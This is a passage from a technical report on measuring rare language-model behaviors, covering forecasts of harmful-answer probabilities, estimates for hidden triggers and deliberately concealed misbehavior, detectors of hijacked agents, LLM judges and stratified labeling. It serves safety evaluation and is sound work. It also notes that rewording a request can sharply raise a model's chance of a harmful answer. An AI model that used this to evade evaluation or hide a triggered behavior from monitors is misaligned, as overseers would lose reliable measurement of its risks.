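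All the true probabilities lie between 10^−9 and 10^−5, so a constant estimate of 10^−7 would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100. At α = 1.5, its loss on any token would be at most 16.2, which is lower than every average in the table. At α = 2, a constant estimate of 10^−5 would have a loss of at most 8.2, far less than QLD's average on the two larger models. Choosing these constants requires knowing the range in advance, and they can't distinguish one token from another. But the comparison shows how strongly a few severe underestimates affect the averages, so a report on such methods should include a constant baseline.

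The true values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 10^−9 would appear only about four times in 2^32 samples, which gives its measured probability a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5, but it kept its advantage when they gave extra weight to the rarest of the remaining tokens.

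### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A developer who has tested only a thousand prompts may want to know how likely the worst of a million is to produce a behavior. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer to that prompt shows the behavior. One safe answer is weak evidence that a prompt is safe, but an elicitation probability of 10^−4 indicates more risk than one of 10^−8, even if neither prompt has yet produced the behavior.

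Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a simple pattern in the tail:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by two thirds. The forecast is then that one prompt in 10,000 has a probability above 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has a probability above 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the evaluation. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect this pattern.

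*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* tested forecasts on several Claude models, using harmful requests about 19 chemical and biological substances. Most tests measured a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that the model would answer with one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling answers. The forecasts used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

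The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the prompts instead of extrapolating from the riskiest ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolated forecasts.

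A developer can also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model gives one answer to each of n prompts:

chance of any failure = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues made such forecasts for up to 500,000 prompts. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method. Across their experiments, the forecasts extended to at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the evaluation had covered.

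Measuring the chance that a model gives any useful harmful answer, rather than one fixed sentence, requires repeated sampling. In a smaller test of this kind with Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts of whether any prompt would have an elicitation probability above 0.5 were correct in 75% of cases. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed, and Angell and colleagues later provided such a method.

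Angell and colleagues also showed why testing one version of each request isn't enough. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive. Rewording one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from 1.3 × 10^−7 to 0.28. They then used a random 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, with good results. But nearly every original request would have had versions in both groups, so this tests forecasts for new wordings more than for new subjects.

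Forecasting also assumes that the riskiest prompts in the evaluation resemble the even riskier ones in deployment. If the evaluation never included a hidden trigger, the ten highest elicitation probabilities would describe only the model's ordinary failures. Jones and colleagues drew their evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source and didn't test what happens when the sources differ.

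### What have these methods been able to measure?

The studies that verified the smallest probabilities used the simplest behaviors. Wu and Hilton's benchmark, which Parulekar and Liu also used, has models with at most four layers, inputs made of independent random tokens, and behaviors that consist of a single token. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about one token could filter it out. More important failures, such as carrying out a harmful plan, involve long outputs and interaction with the outside world.

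Angell and colleagues and Liu and colleagues moved on to full answers, using models that ranged up to at least eight billion parameters, but they estimated probabilities one prompt at a time. Liu and colleagues' harmful-request tests on Llama-3.1-8B involved rates between 0.25% and 3.8%, which plain sampling can measure. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering. They describe how to extend the method to reasoning and longer conversations, though longer conversations would require a model of how users respond.

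Complete answers also need a judge, and when a behavior is rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases, just as rater errors can outnumber real examples of a rare concept. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the estimate will approach 10^−4 even for a model that never gives a harmful answer, and importance sampling won't correct this error.

Every estimate also depends on the distribution of inputs. To test for deliberately hidden misbehavior, Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in use, and estimating whether the model ever does something catastrophic on it. But a broad distribution makes specific triggers very rare. Their models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so if every token were equally likely, a particular two-token trigger in a fixed position would have a probability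 of about 4 × 10^−10, which is below the range they tested. A ten-token trigger would have a probability of about 10^−47.

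## Which evaluation designs keep their statistical power?

To test whether an explanation of a behavior is right, an evaluator has to compare it with the model on cases where the behavior occurs. Estimating how often the behavior occurs isn't enough. The number of these positive cases limits how small a difference the comparison can detect, so a good design starts with the number of positives needed and works backwards to the cases, labels and model runs required to obtain them.

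### How many positives does the test need?

If an explanation's true score on positives is s, and the evaluator tests it on n of them, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

With 884 positives, an evaluator can measure a true score of 15% to within about 2 percentage points. With only ten positives, the margin is about 22 points, so the result could be anywhere from zero to 37%.

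| Positives | Margin at a true score of 15% | Margin at 50% | Random cases needed at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 points | 31 points | 10,000 |
| 100 | 7.0 | 9.8 | 100,000 |
| 400 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 400,000 |
| 884 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 884,000 |

The last column grows as the behavior becomes rarer. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that the number of random labels needed to estimate recall to a given precision is proportional to 1/p, where p is the prevalence. The number needed to estimate accuracy has no such factor, which is one reason accuracy is so much easier to report.

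Zhang and colleagues left two tasks out of their circuit study because the models made only seven errors on one and five on the other. If a circuit reproduced none of seven errors, the true rate at which it reproduces the model's errors could still be as high as 35%. Setting a minimum number of errors in advance keeps evaluators from drawing conclusions from a handful of cases, but it leaves some behaviors unevaluated.

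The formula assumes independent positives, so 100 variants of five prompts count as far fewer than 100 positives. It also assumes that nobody used the same positives to build the explanation. Zhang and colleagues used separate sets of names prompts to find circuits, choose among them and test them. These sets contained 135, 95 and 884 errors, respectively.

### Sample by outcome and restore the weights

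The compute needed to find positives is separate from the compute needed to test an explanation on them. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on all 100,000 test prompts and used the answer key to find its 884 errors. They then ran each circuit on every error but on only 10,000 of the 99,116 prompts the model answered correctly, reducing the prompts per circuit from 100,000 to 10,884.

To recover the overall score, each case needs a weight equal to the number of original cases it represents. An error has a weight of 1. If every correct prompt had the same chance of selection, each selected one has a weight of 99,116/10,000, or 9.91. For the manual circuit under mean ablation, the calculation is:

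- Errors: 15.2% of 884 is about 134 matches, which still count as 134.
- Correct answers: 99.5% of 10,000 is 9,950 matches, which count as about 98,620.
- Overall agreement: (134 + 98,620)/100,000, or 98.8%.

Without the weights, the result would be 10,084/10,884, or 92.6%. That figure is too low because errors make up 8% of the sample but only 0.9% of the original prompts.

The smaller sample makes the score on correct answers less precise, with a margin of error of about 0.14 points instead of 0.04, but the score on errors is just as precise as before. The design requires the evaluator to know every outcome before sampling, which is possible when an answer key exists but not when a person has to read each response. The evaluator must also group cases by what the original model did, so that the test is the same for every explanation.

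Unequal weights reduce the precision of an overall average. The usual summary is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the 10,884 prompts, it is about 10,170, so little is lost. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest that reports this figure every day. They add that for rare violations, the number of positives in the sample limits precision.

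Some evaluators discard positives to give the test set a realistic prevalence. Abbasi and colleagues did this in an early version of their study of hijacked agents, where a 2% prevalence with 825 negatives left room for only about 17 of the 831 positives. They later kept every positive and used the recall and false positive rate at each threshold to calculate what precision would be at 2% prevalence. For one detector, discarding positives had made the interval around the area under the precision-recall curve 2.46 times wider. Narrowing the interval by that much through collecting more data would take about six times as many cases.

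Jaspers and colleagues used only about 232 of RARE25's 3,232 test images of neoplasia in each resample. If the images are independent, a recall of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 points with 232 images and 1 point with all 3,232. The winner ranked first in only 60% of resamples, which may therefore overstate how uncertain the ranking was.

### Score each stratum beside an explanation that knows nothing

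Once the sample contains enough positives, the evaluator can score them separately. For a yes-or-no behavior, the two scores are the explanation's recall and its false positive rate, and the simplest baselines follow from arithmetic:

| Explanation | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts "no" | 0% | 0% |
| Predicts "yes" at random for 5% of cases | 5% | 5% |
| Always predicts "yes" | 100% | 100% |

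Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate, is zero in every row. A perfect explanation has a J of 1. An explanation can raise its overall agreement, but not its J, by always giving the common answer.

More complicated explanations need a random control with the same structure. When Zhang and colleagues enlarged the manual names circuit, random additions alone raised its agreement on errors from 14.2% to a median of 29.3%.

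A control can also show that a repair to a circuit is trivial. In another test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the components outside a circuit with values taken from prompts the model had answered wrongly. This raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors, but so did adding a constant to the score of the wrong name. For a similar loss of correct answers, the constant raised agreement at least as much. The replacement values may therefore have biased the circuit toward wrong answers without capturing why the model made particular errors.

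When there are more than two possible answers, a circuit and the model can both be wrong on a prompt but give different answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest also reporting how often the circuit gives any wrong answer on the prompts the model gets wrong. If a circuit matches 40% of the model's errors and is wrong on 70% of those prompts, it gives a different wrong answer on 30% and the correct answer on the remaining 30%.

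These controls require extra runs but no extra labels. They assume that the random explanations differ from the real one only in the choice of components or features.

### Compare explanations on the same cases

Two explanations often succeed on the same easy positives and fail on the same hard ones. A paired test ignores those cases and counts only the ones where exactly one explanation is right. Suppose explanations A and B have the following results on 100 positives:

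| | B is right | B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A is right | 46 | 14 |
| A is wrong | 4 | 36 |

Suppose explanations A and B are tested on the same 100 cases, and A scores 60% while B scores 50%. Only the 18 cases where one is right and the other is wrong help to compare them. A is right on 14 of these and B on 4. If the explanations were equally good, each of these cases would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. If A and B had been tested on separate sets of 100 cases, equally good explanations would differ by at least 10 percentage points about 15% of the time.

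Pairing also reduces the number of positives needed. To detect this 10-point difference with 80% power, an evaluator needs about 139 shared positives, compared with 384 for each explanation if the cases are separate. The size of the reduction depends on how often both explanations succeed or fail on the same positives. If their successes were unrelated, the paired test would need about 390 shared positives.

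Abbasi and colleagues found a difference between two detectors by scoring both on the same resampled cases. The detectors had AUROCs of 0.879 (interval 0.862 to 0.895) and 0.856 (interval 0.837 to 0.874). Those overlapping intervals would have obscured the difference, but the interval for the difference itself ran from 0.002 to 0.043, which excludes zero.

Testing many explanations creates more chances for a false discovery. Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/k, where k is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Comparing five explanations in pairs requires ten tests, so the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.005. The 3% result above would not pass. Choosing one main comparison in advance avoids the need for this stricter threshold.

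A few wrong labels can also change the conclusion. If one of the 14 cases that favored A actually favored B, the chance would rise from 3% to about 10%. As a useful check, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) counts how many labels would have to change to erase a difference. In its data, one difference would disappear if seven of 600 labels changed, while another would take 50 changes.

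### Put a limit on the worst cases

An average over positive examples can still hide a few on which an explanation fails badly. Reporting the worst observed score helps, but that score tends to get worse as the sample grows. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proved a result that uses a sample to bound a percentile of the scores instead.

Let x_p be the true p-th percentile of the divergence between a circuit and its model, so that a share p of cases have a divergence of at most x_p. The evaluator draws n independent cases, sorts their divergences from smallest to largest, and reports the one in position (p + ε)n, rounded up. The probability that the reported value is at least x_p is

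P(X ≤ k − 1), where k is that position and X is binomial with n trials and probability p

To protect against an unlucky sample, the evaluator reports a value slightly farther out in the tail, set by the allowance ε. For the 99th percentile with 95% confidence and an allowance of 0.5 percentage points, n is 1,049. The evaluator then reports the sixth-largest divergence and can be 95% confident that at least 99% of cases are no worse. For the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and an allowance of 0.05 percentage points, the paper gives n as 31,236.

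A larger allowance requires fewer cases but gives a looser limit. An evaluator who reports the largest divergence needs the same sample sizes for 95% confidence as for probe thresholds: 59 cases for the 95th percentile, 299 for the 99th and 2,995 for the 99.9th.

The result requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the cases must be independent. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reused the same prompts across their million pairs, so they counted the pairs as only 1,000 independent samples and calculated a confidence of about 93% for the 99th percentile.

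A 99th-percentile limit over all cases doesn't constrain a circuit's performance on a behavior that occurs in less than 1% of them. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a circuit could be completely wrong on every positive and still have an excellent 99th percentile. The evaluator therefore has to apply the method to the positives alone, where a sample of 59 is realistic but one of 1,049 may not be.

### Can an automated judge supply the labels?

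So far, we have assumed that the evaluator knows which cases are positive. When identifying them requires reading responses, an automated judge can read far more than people can, but its false alarms create a problem.

Suppose a behavior occurs in 0.1% of cases, and a judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The judge correctly flags 0.09% of all cases and wrongly flags about 0.50%. It therefore flags 0.59% in total, almost six times the true rate, and only 15% of its flags are correct. An explanation that perfectly predicted the behavior would appear to miss 85% of the cases the judge flagged.

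If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the prevalence:

prevalence = (g − f) / (r − f)

Here g is the share of cases the judge flags, r is its recall and f is its false positive rate. In the example, (0.005895 − 0.005)/(0.9 − 0.005) is 0.001, the correct answer.

In practice, r and f are estimates from cases that people have labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include that uncertainty in the variance:

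variance = [g(1 − g)/N + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

N is the number of cases the judge reads, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labeled negatives and positives. When p is small, the middle term dominates. If people label 1,000 negatives, we expect five false alarms, and the 95% margin on the corrected prevalence is 0.49 points. An estimate of 0.1% is then compatible with a true prevalence anywhere from zero to about 0.6%.

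Using the same number of labels to estimate prevalence directly would be more precise:

| Labels | Margin after correcting the judge | Margin from labeling random cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.49 points | 0.20 points |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The left column favors the judge because it assumes that the judge reads an unlimited number of cases and that its recall is known exactly. Correction beats direct labeling only if the judge has a much lower false positive rate. With randomly chosen labels and a recall of 90%, that rate would have to be below about 0.07%.

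Lee and colleagues propose dividing the labels unevenly between positives and negatives, using a pilot sample of perhaps ten of each. For a very rare behavior, nearly all the labels should go to negatives. But if the true false-alarm rate is 0.5%, ten negatives would contain no false alarms 95% of the time, so a pilot of that size can't measure the false-alarm rate, which matters most.

Published corrections have run into these limits:

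- *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labeled examples for estimating how often its judge correctly recognized one of the two classes in a set of film recommendations. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero.
- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a false positive rate of 3.2% from 94 negatives. Its method reports a prevalence of zero whenever the judge flags less than 3.2% of cases, so it couldn't detect a behavior at 0.1%.
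- *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a judge that flagged nothing at all. No correction can recover the true rate from that, because the judge's output contains no information about it.

Reusing a judge's error rates from one model for another can distort a comparison between the two. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that any mismatch between the judge's error rates on the two models introduces an error proportional to 1/J, where J is recall minus the false positive rate. In a test on biology questions, applying the same correction to both models gave a seemingly confident result that the better model was worse.

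Fiedler recommends checking that J is large and similar for both models, but that isn't enough for a rare behavior. The judge in the example has a J of 0.895. If its false positive rate is 0.5% for one model and 0.6% for the other, the corrected rates will differ by about 0.11 percentage points when the true rates are equal, which is more than the behavior's prevalence.

Dobi and colleagues deal with the problem mainly by tuning their judge's instructions to reduce false positives. They apply the correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. They also measure the judge's errors on cases sampled the same way as those in the main estimate, because an easier set of test cases would overstate its accuracy.

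### Label in stages

Evaluators can avoid the correction by having people check every case the judge flags. In the example, the judge flags about 590 of 100,000 cases. Checking them removes the false alarms and leaves about 90 confirmed positives. Finding 90 positives by labeling random cases would take about 90,000 labels instead of 590.

The positives the judge missed are much harder to find, because the 99,410 unflagged cases contain only about ten. If people read 1,000 of those cases and find none, there could still be up to about 300 positives among the rest, and the judge's recall could be as low as 23%. Two-stage labeling therefore takes little human labeling to collect positives but a lot to show that the collection is complete. An explanation tested only on the positives a judge can recognize may do worse on the others.

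The best way to divide the labels depends on the goal. Neyman allocation, the standard method for estimating a total, gives each group a number of labels proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the outcome within it. In the example, 18% of the labels would go to the flagged cases and 82% to the unflagged ones, because each positive the flag misses adds so much uncertainty to the estimate. With 1,000 labels, this would find about 27 positives, while labeling all 590 flagged cases would find about 90. For testing an explanation, it is therefore usually better to label the flagged cases first.

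Neyman allocation also requires standard deviations that are not known in advance. If a pilot sample contains no positives among the unflagged cases, their estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula assigns them no labels. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) describes a related failure in which Neyman allocation labels some prompts too rarely. One remedy is to choose some of the cases to label uniformly at random.

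If half the cases to be labeled are chosen at random and half according to the judge's scores, every case has at least half the chance of selection it would have in a fully random sample. Its weight is then at most twice what it would be in that sample, so an unexpected positive with a low score can't dominate the estimate as it can in importance sampling. Dobi and colleagues add a small constant to every risk score, which gives some of the same protection by keeping every item eligible for selection.

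*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups a model's answers by its stated confidence and has people check a random sample from each group. Misleading confidence scores make the resulting estimate less precise, but they don't bias it, because it relies only on the random sampling and the size of each group.

The gain varies widely. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divided cases into groups and, within each group, sampled those with high risk scores more often. On a digit classifier that was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave an error estimate with about one ninth the mean squared error of 100 random labels. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling by poorly chosen scores alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding the groups gave a 1.65-fold improvement.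 For more ordinary human ratings, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) found that dividing labels unevenly between two groups saved at most 12.9%.

Adaptive labeling improves the scores as labels arrive. The method of Marchant and Rubinstein repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of cases, favoring those most likely to make the estimate more precise.
2. Have people label the batch.
3. Record each case's weight, the probability of drawing it at random divided by the probability of drawing it in this batch.
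4. Update the predicted labels for all the remaining cases, and use them to choose the next batch.

The weights keep the estimate correct in the long run even though earlier labels influence later choices. The method was at least competitive with four alternatives in six of seven tests. It takes more time than labeling everything at once, and it assumes that every case that could affect the result always has some chance of being selected.

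Labels chosen to train a better detector shouldn't serve as an unweighted test set, and training on them may not improve the detector on the measure that matters. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) tested the common strategy of labeling the cases where a classifier's output is most uncertain. On one dataset, this raised balanced accuracy by 1.1 points compared with random labeling, but it lowered recall by 3.2 points at a 1% false positive rate and by 9.2 points at a 10% rate. Positives were the larger class in that dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how large the loss would be for a rare behavior.

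### Can artificial positives fill the gap?

When natural positives are too scarce, an evaluator can write synthetic ones, prompt the model until it misbehaves, or train the behavior into a model. Each method can cheaply produce hundreds of cases. But, as with planted behaviors, artificial positives may share features that natural ones lack.

Abbasi and colleagues trained five kinds of detector on synthetic agent runs and tested them on recorded runs from another benchmark. All five had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. The same kinds of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on the recorded runs, so the task was possible. The synthetic runs had the telltale text templates mentioned earlier. For example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless runs but 5% of attacked ones. The two benchmarks also differed in their tools and their definitions of an attack, so we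 can't tell from this experiment how much of the failure came from using synthetic data.

Synthetic positives are still useful if the evaluator scores them separately from natural ones. Suppose an explanation is right on 450 of 500 synthetic positives but only six of 12 natural ones. The combined score is 89%, which hides the failure on natural cases. The natural cases alone are strong evidence that the explanation does worse on them, because an explanation with a true accuracy of 90% would get six or fewer of 12 right only about once in 2,000 tries.

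Twelve natural positives are too few to rule out a smaller difference. If the true score on natural cases were 70%, a test at the 5% level would detect the drop from 90% only about half the time. Artificial positives therefore add power to detect an explanation's faults, such as a dependence on certain words, but they can't replace natural positives as evidence that the explanation works in use.

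### A plan for a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 cases

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a 10-point difference between two explanations of a behavior with a prevalence of 0.01%. If the explanations overlap as much as A and B did, the paired test needs about 139 positives for 80% power. Finding that many by random labeling would take about 1.4 million labels.

The evaluator instead runs the model on two million cases, which should contain about 200 positives, and has a judge score every response. At a loose threshold, the judge has 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate. At a strict one, it has 70% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate. The two thresholds divide the cases into three groups:

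| Judge's score | Cases | Expected positives | Labels | Positives found | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,140 | 140 | 1,140 | 140 | 1 |
| Middle | 9,039 | 40 | 3,013 | 13 | 3 |
| Low | 1,989,821 | 20 | 3,000 | probably 0 | 663 |

This design takes 7,153 labels and yields about 153 positives. Because the positives have unequal weights, they give about as much precision as 125 equally weighted ones. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points for a score near 50%, and the comparison has about 75% power. Labeling the rest of the middle group would take another 6,026 labels and raise the power to about 89%.

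The evaluator then runs both explanations, along with the random and always-"no" baselines, on the human-labeled positives and negatives. To compare the explanations, the evaluator resamples cases within each group, keeping the two results for each case together. With 95% confidence, the largest divergence among the 140 positives in the high group is an upper bound on about the 98th percentile of divergence. This bound applies only to positives that the judge recognizes easily.

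The explanations also need to be tested on negatives. Almost every case in the low group is negative, so the evaluator can run the explanations on 50,000 of them without labeling any first, then have people check only the cases where an explanation predicts the behavior. The roughly 4,000 false alarms that people have already labeled may matter more, because they represent about 10,000 cases that resemble the behavior. An explanation that wrongly predicted the behavior in a tenth of those cases would make 1,000 false predictions, five times the number of real positives.

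The plan doesn't establish how many positives the judge missed. If people find none among the 3,000 sampled low-scoring cases, there could still be up to about 2,000 among all the low-scoring cases, ten times the number the evaluator expected in total. Reducing this limit to 20 would take about 300,000 labels. The sample also has about a 3% chance of containing a positive, which would have a weight of 663 and raise the estimated total from about 180 to more than 800.

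A second screen that uses different evidence, such as a probe on the model's activations, can check the judge's recall with less work. If people confirm 150 positives among the probe's flags and the judge had flagged 135 of them, the judge's estimated recall is 90%. This assumes that the two screens miss cases independently. If both miss the same subtle form of the behavior, the estimate will be too high, and the explanations will not have been tested on that form.
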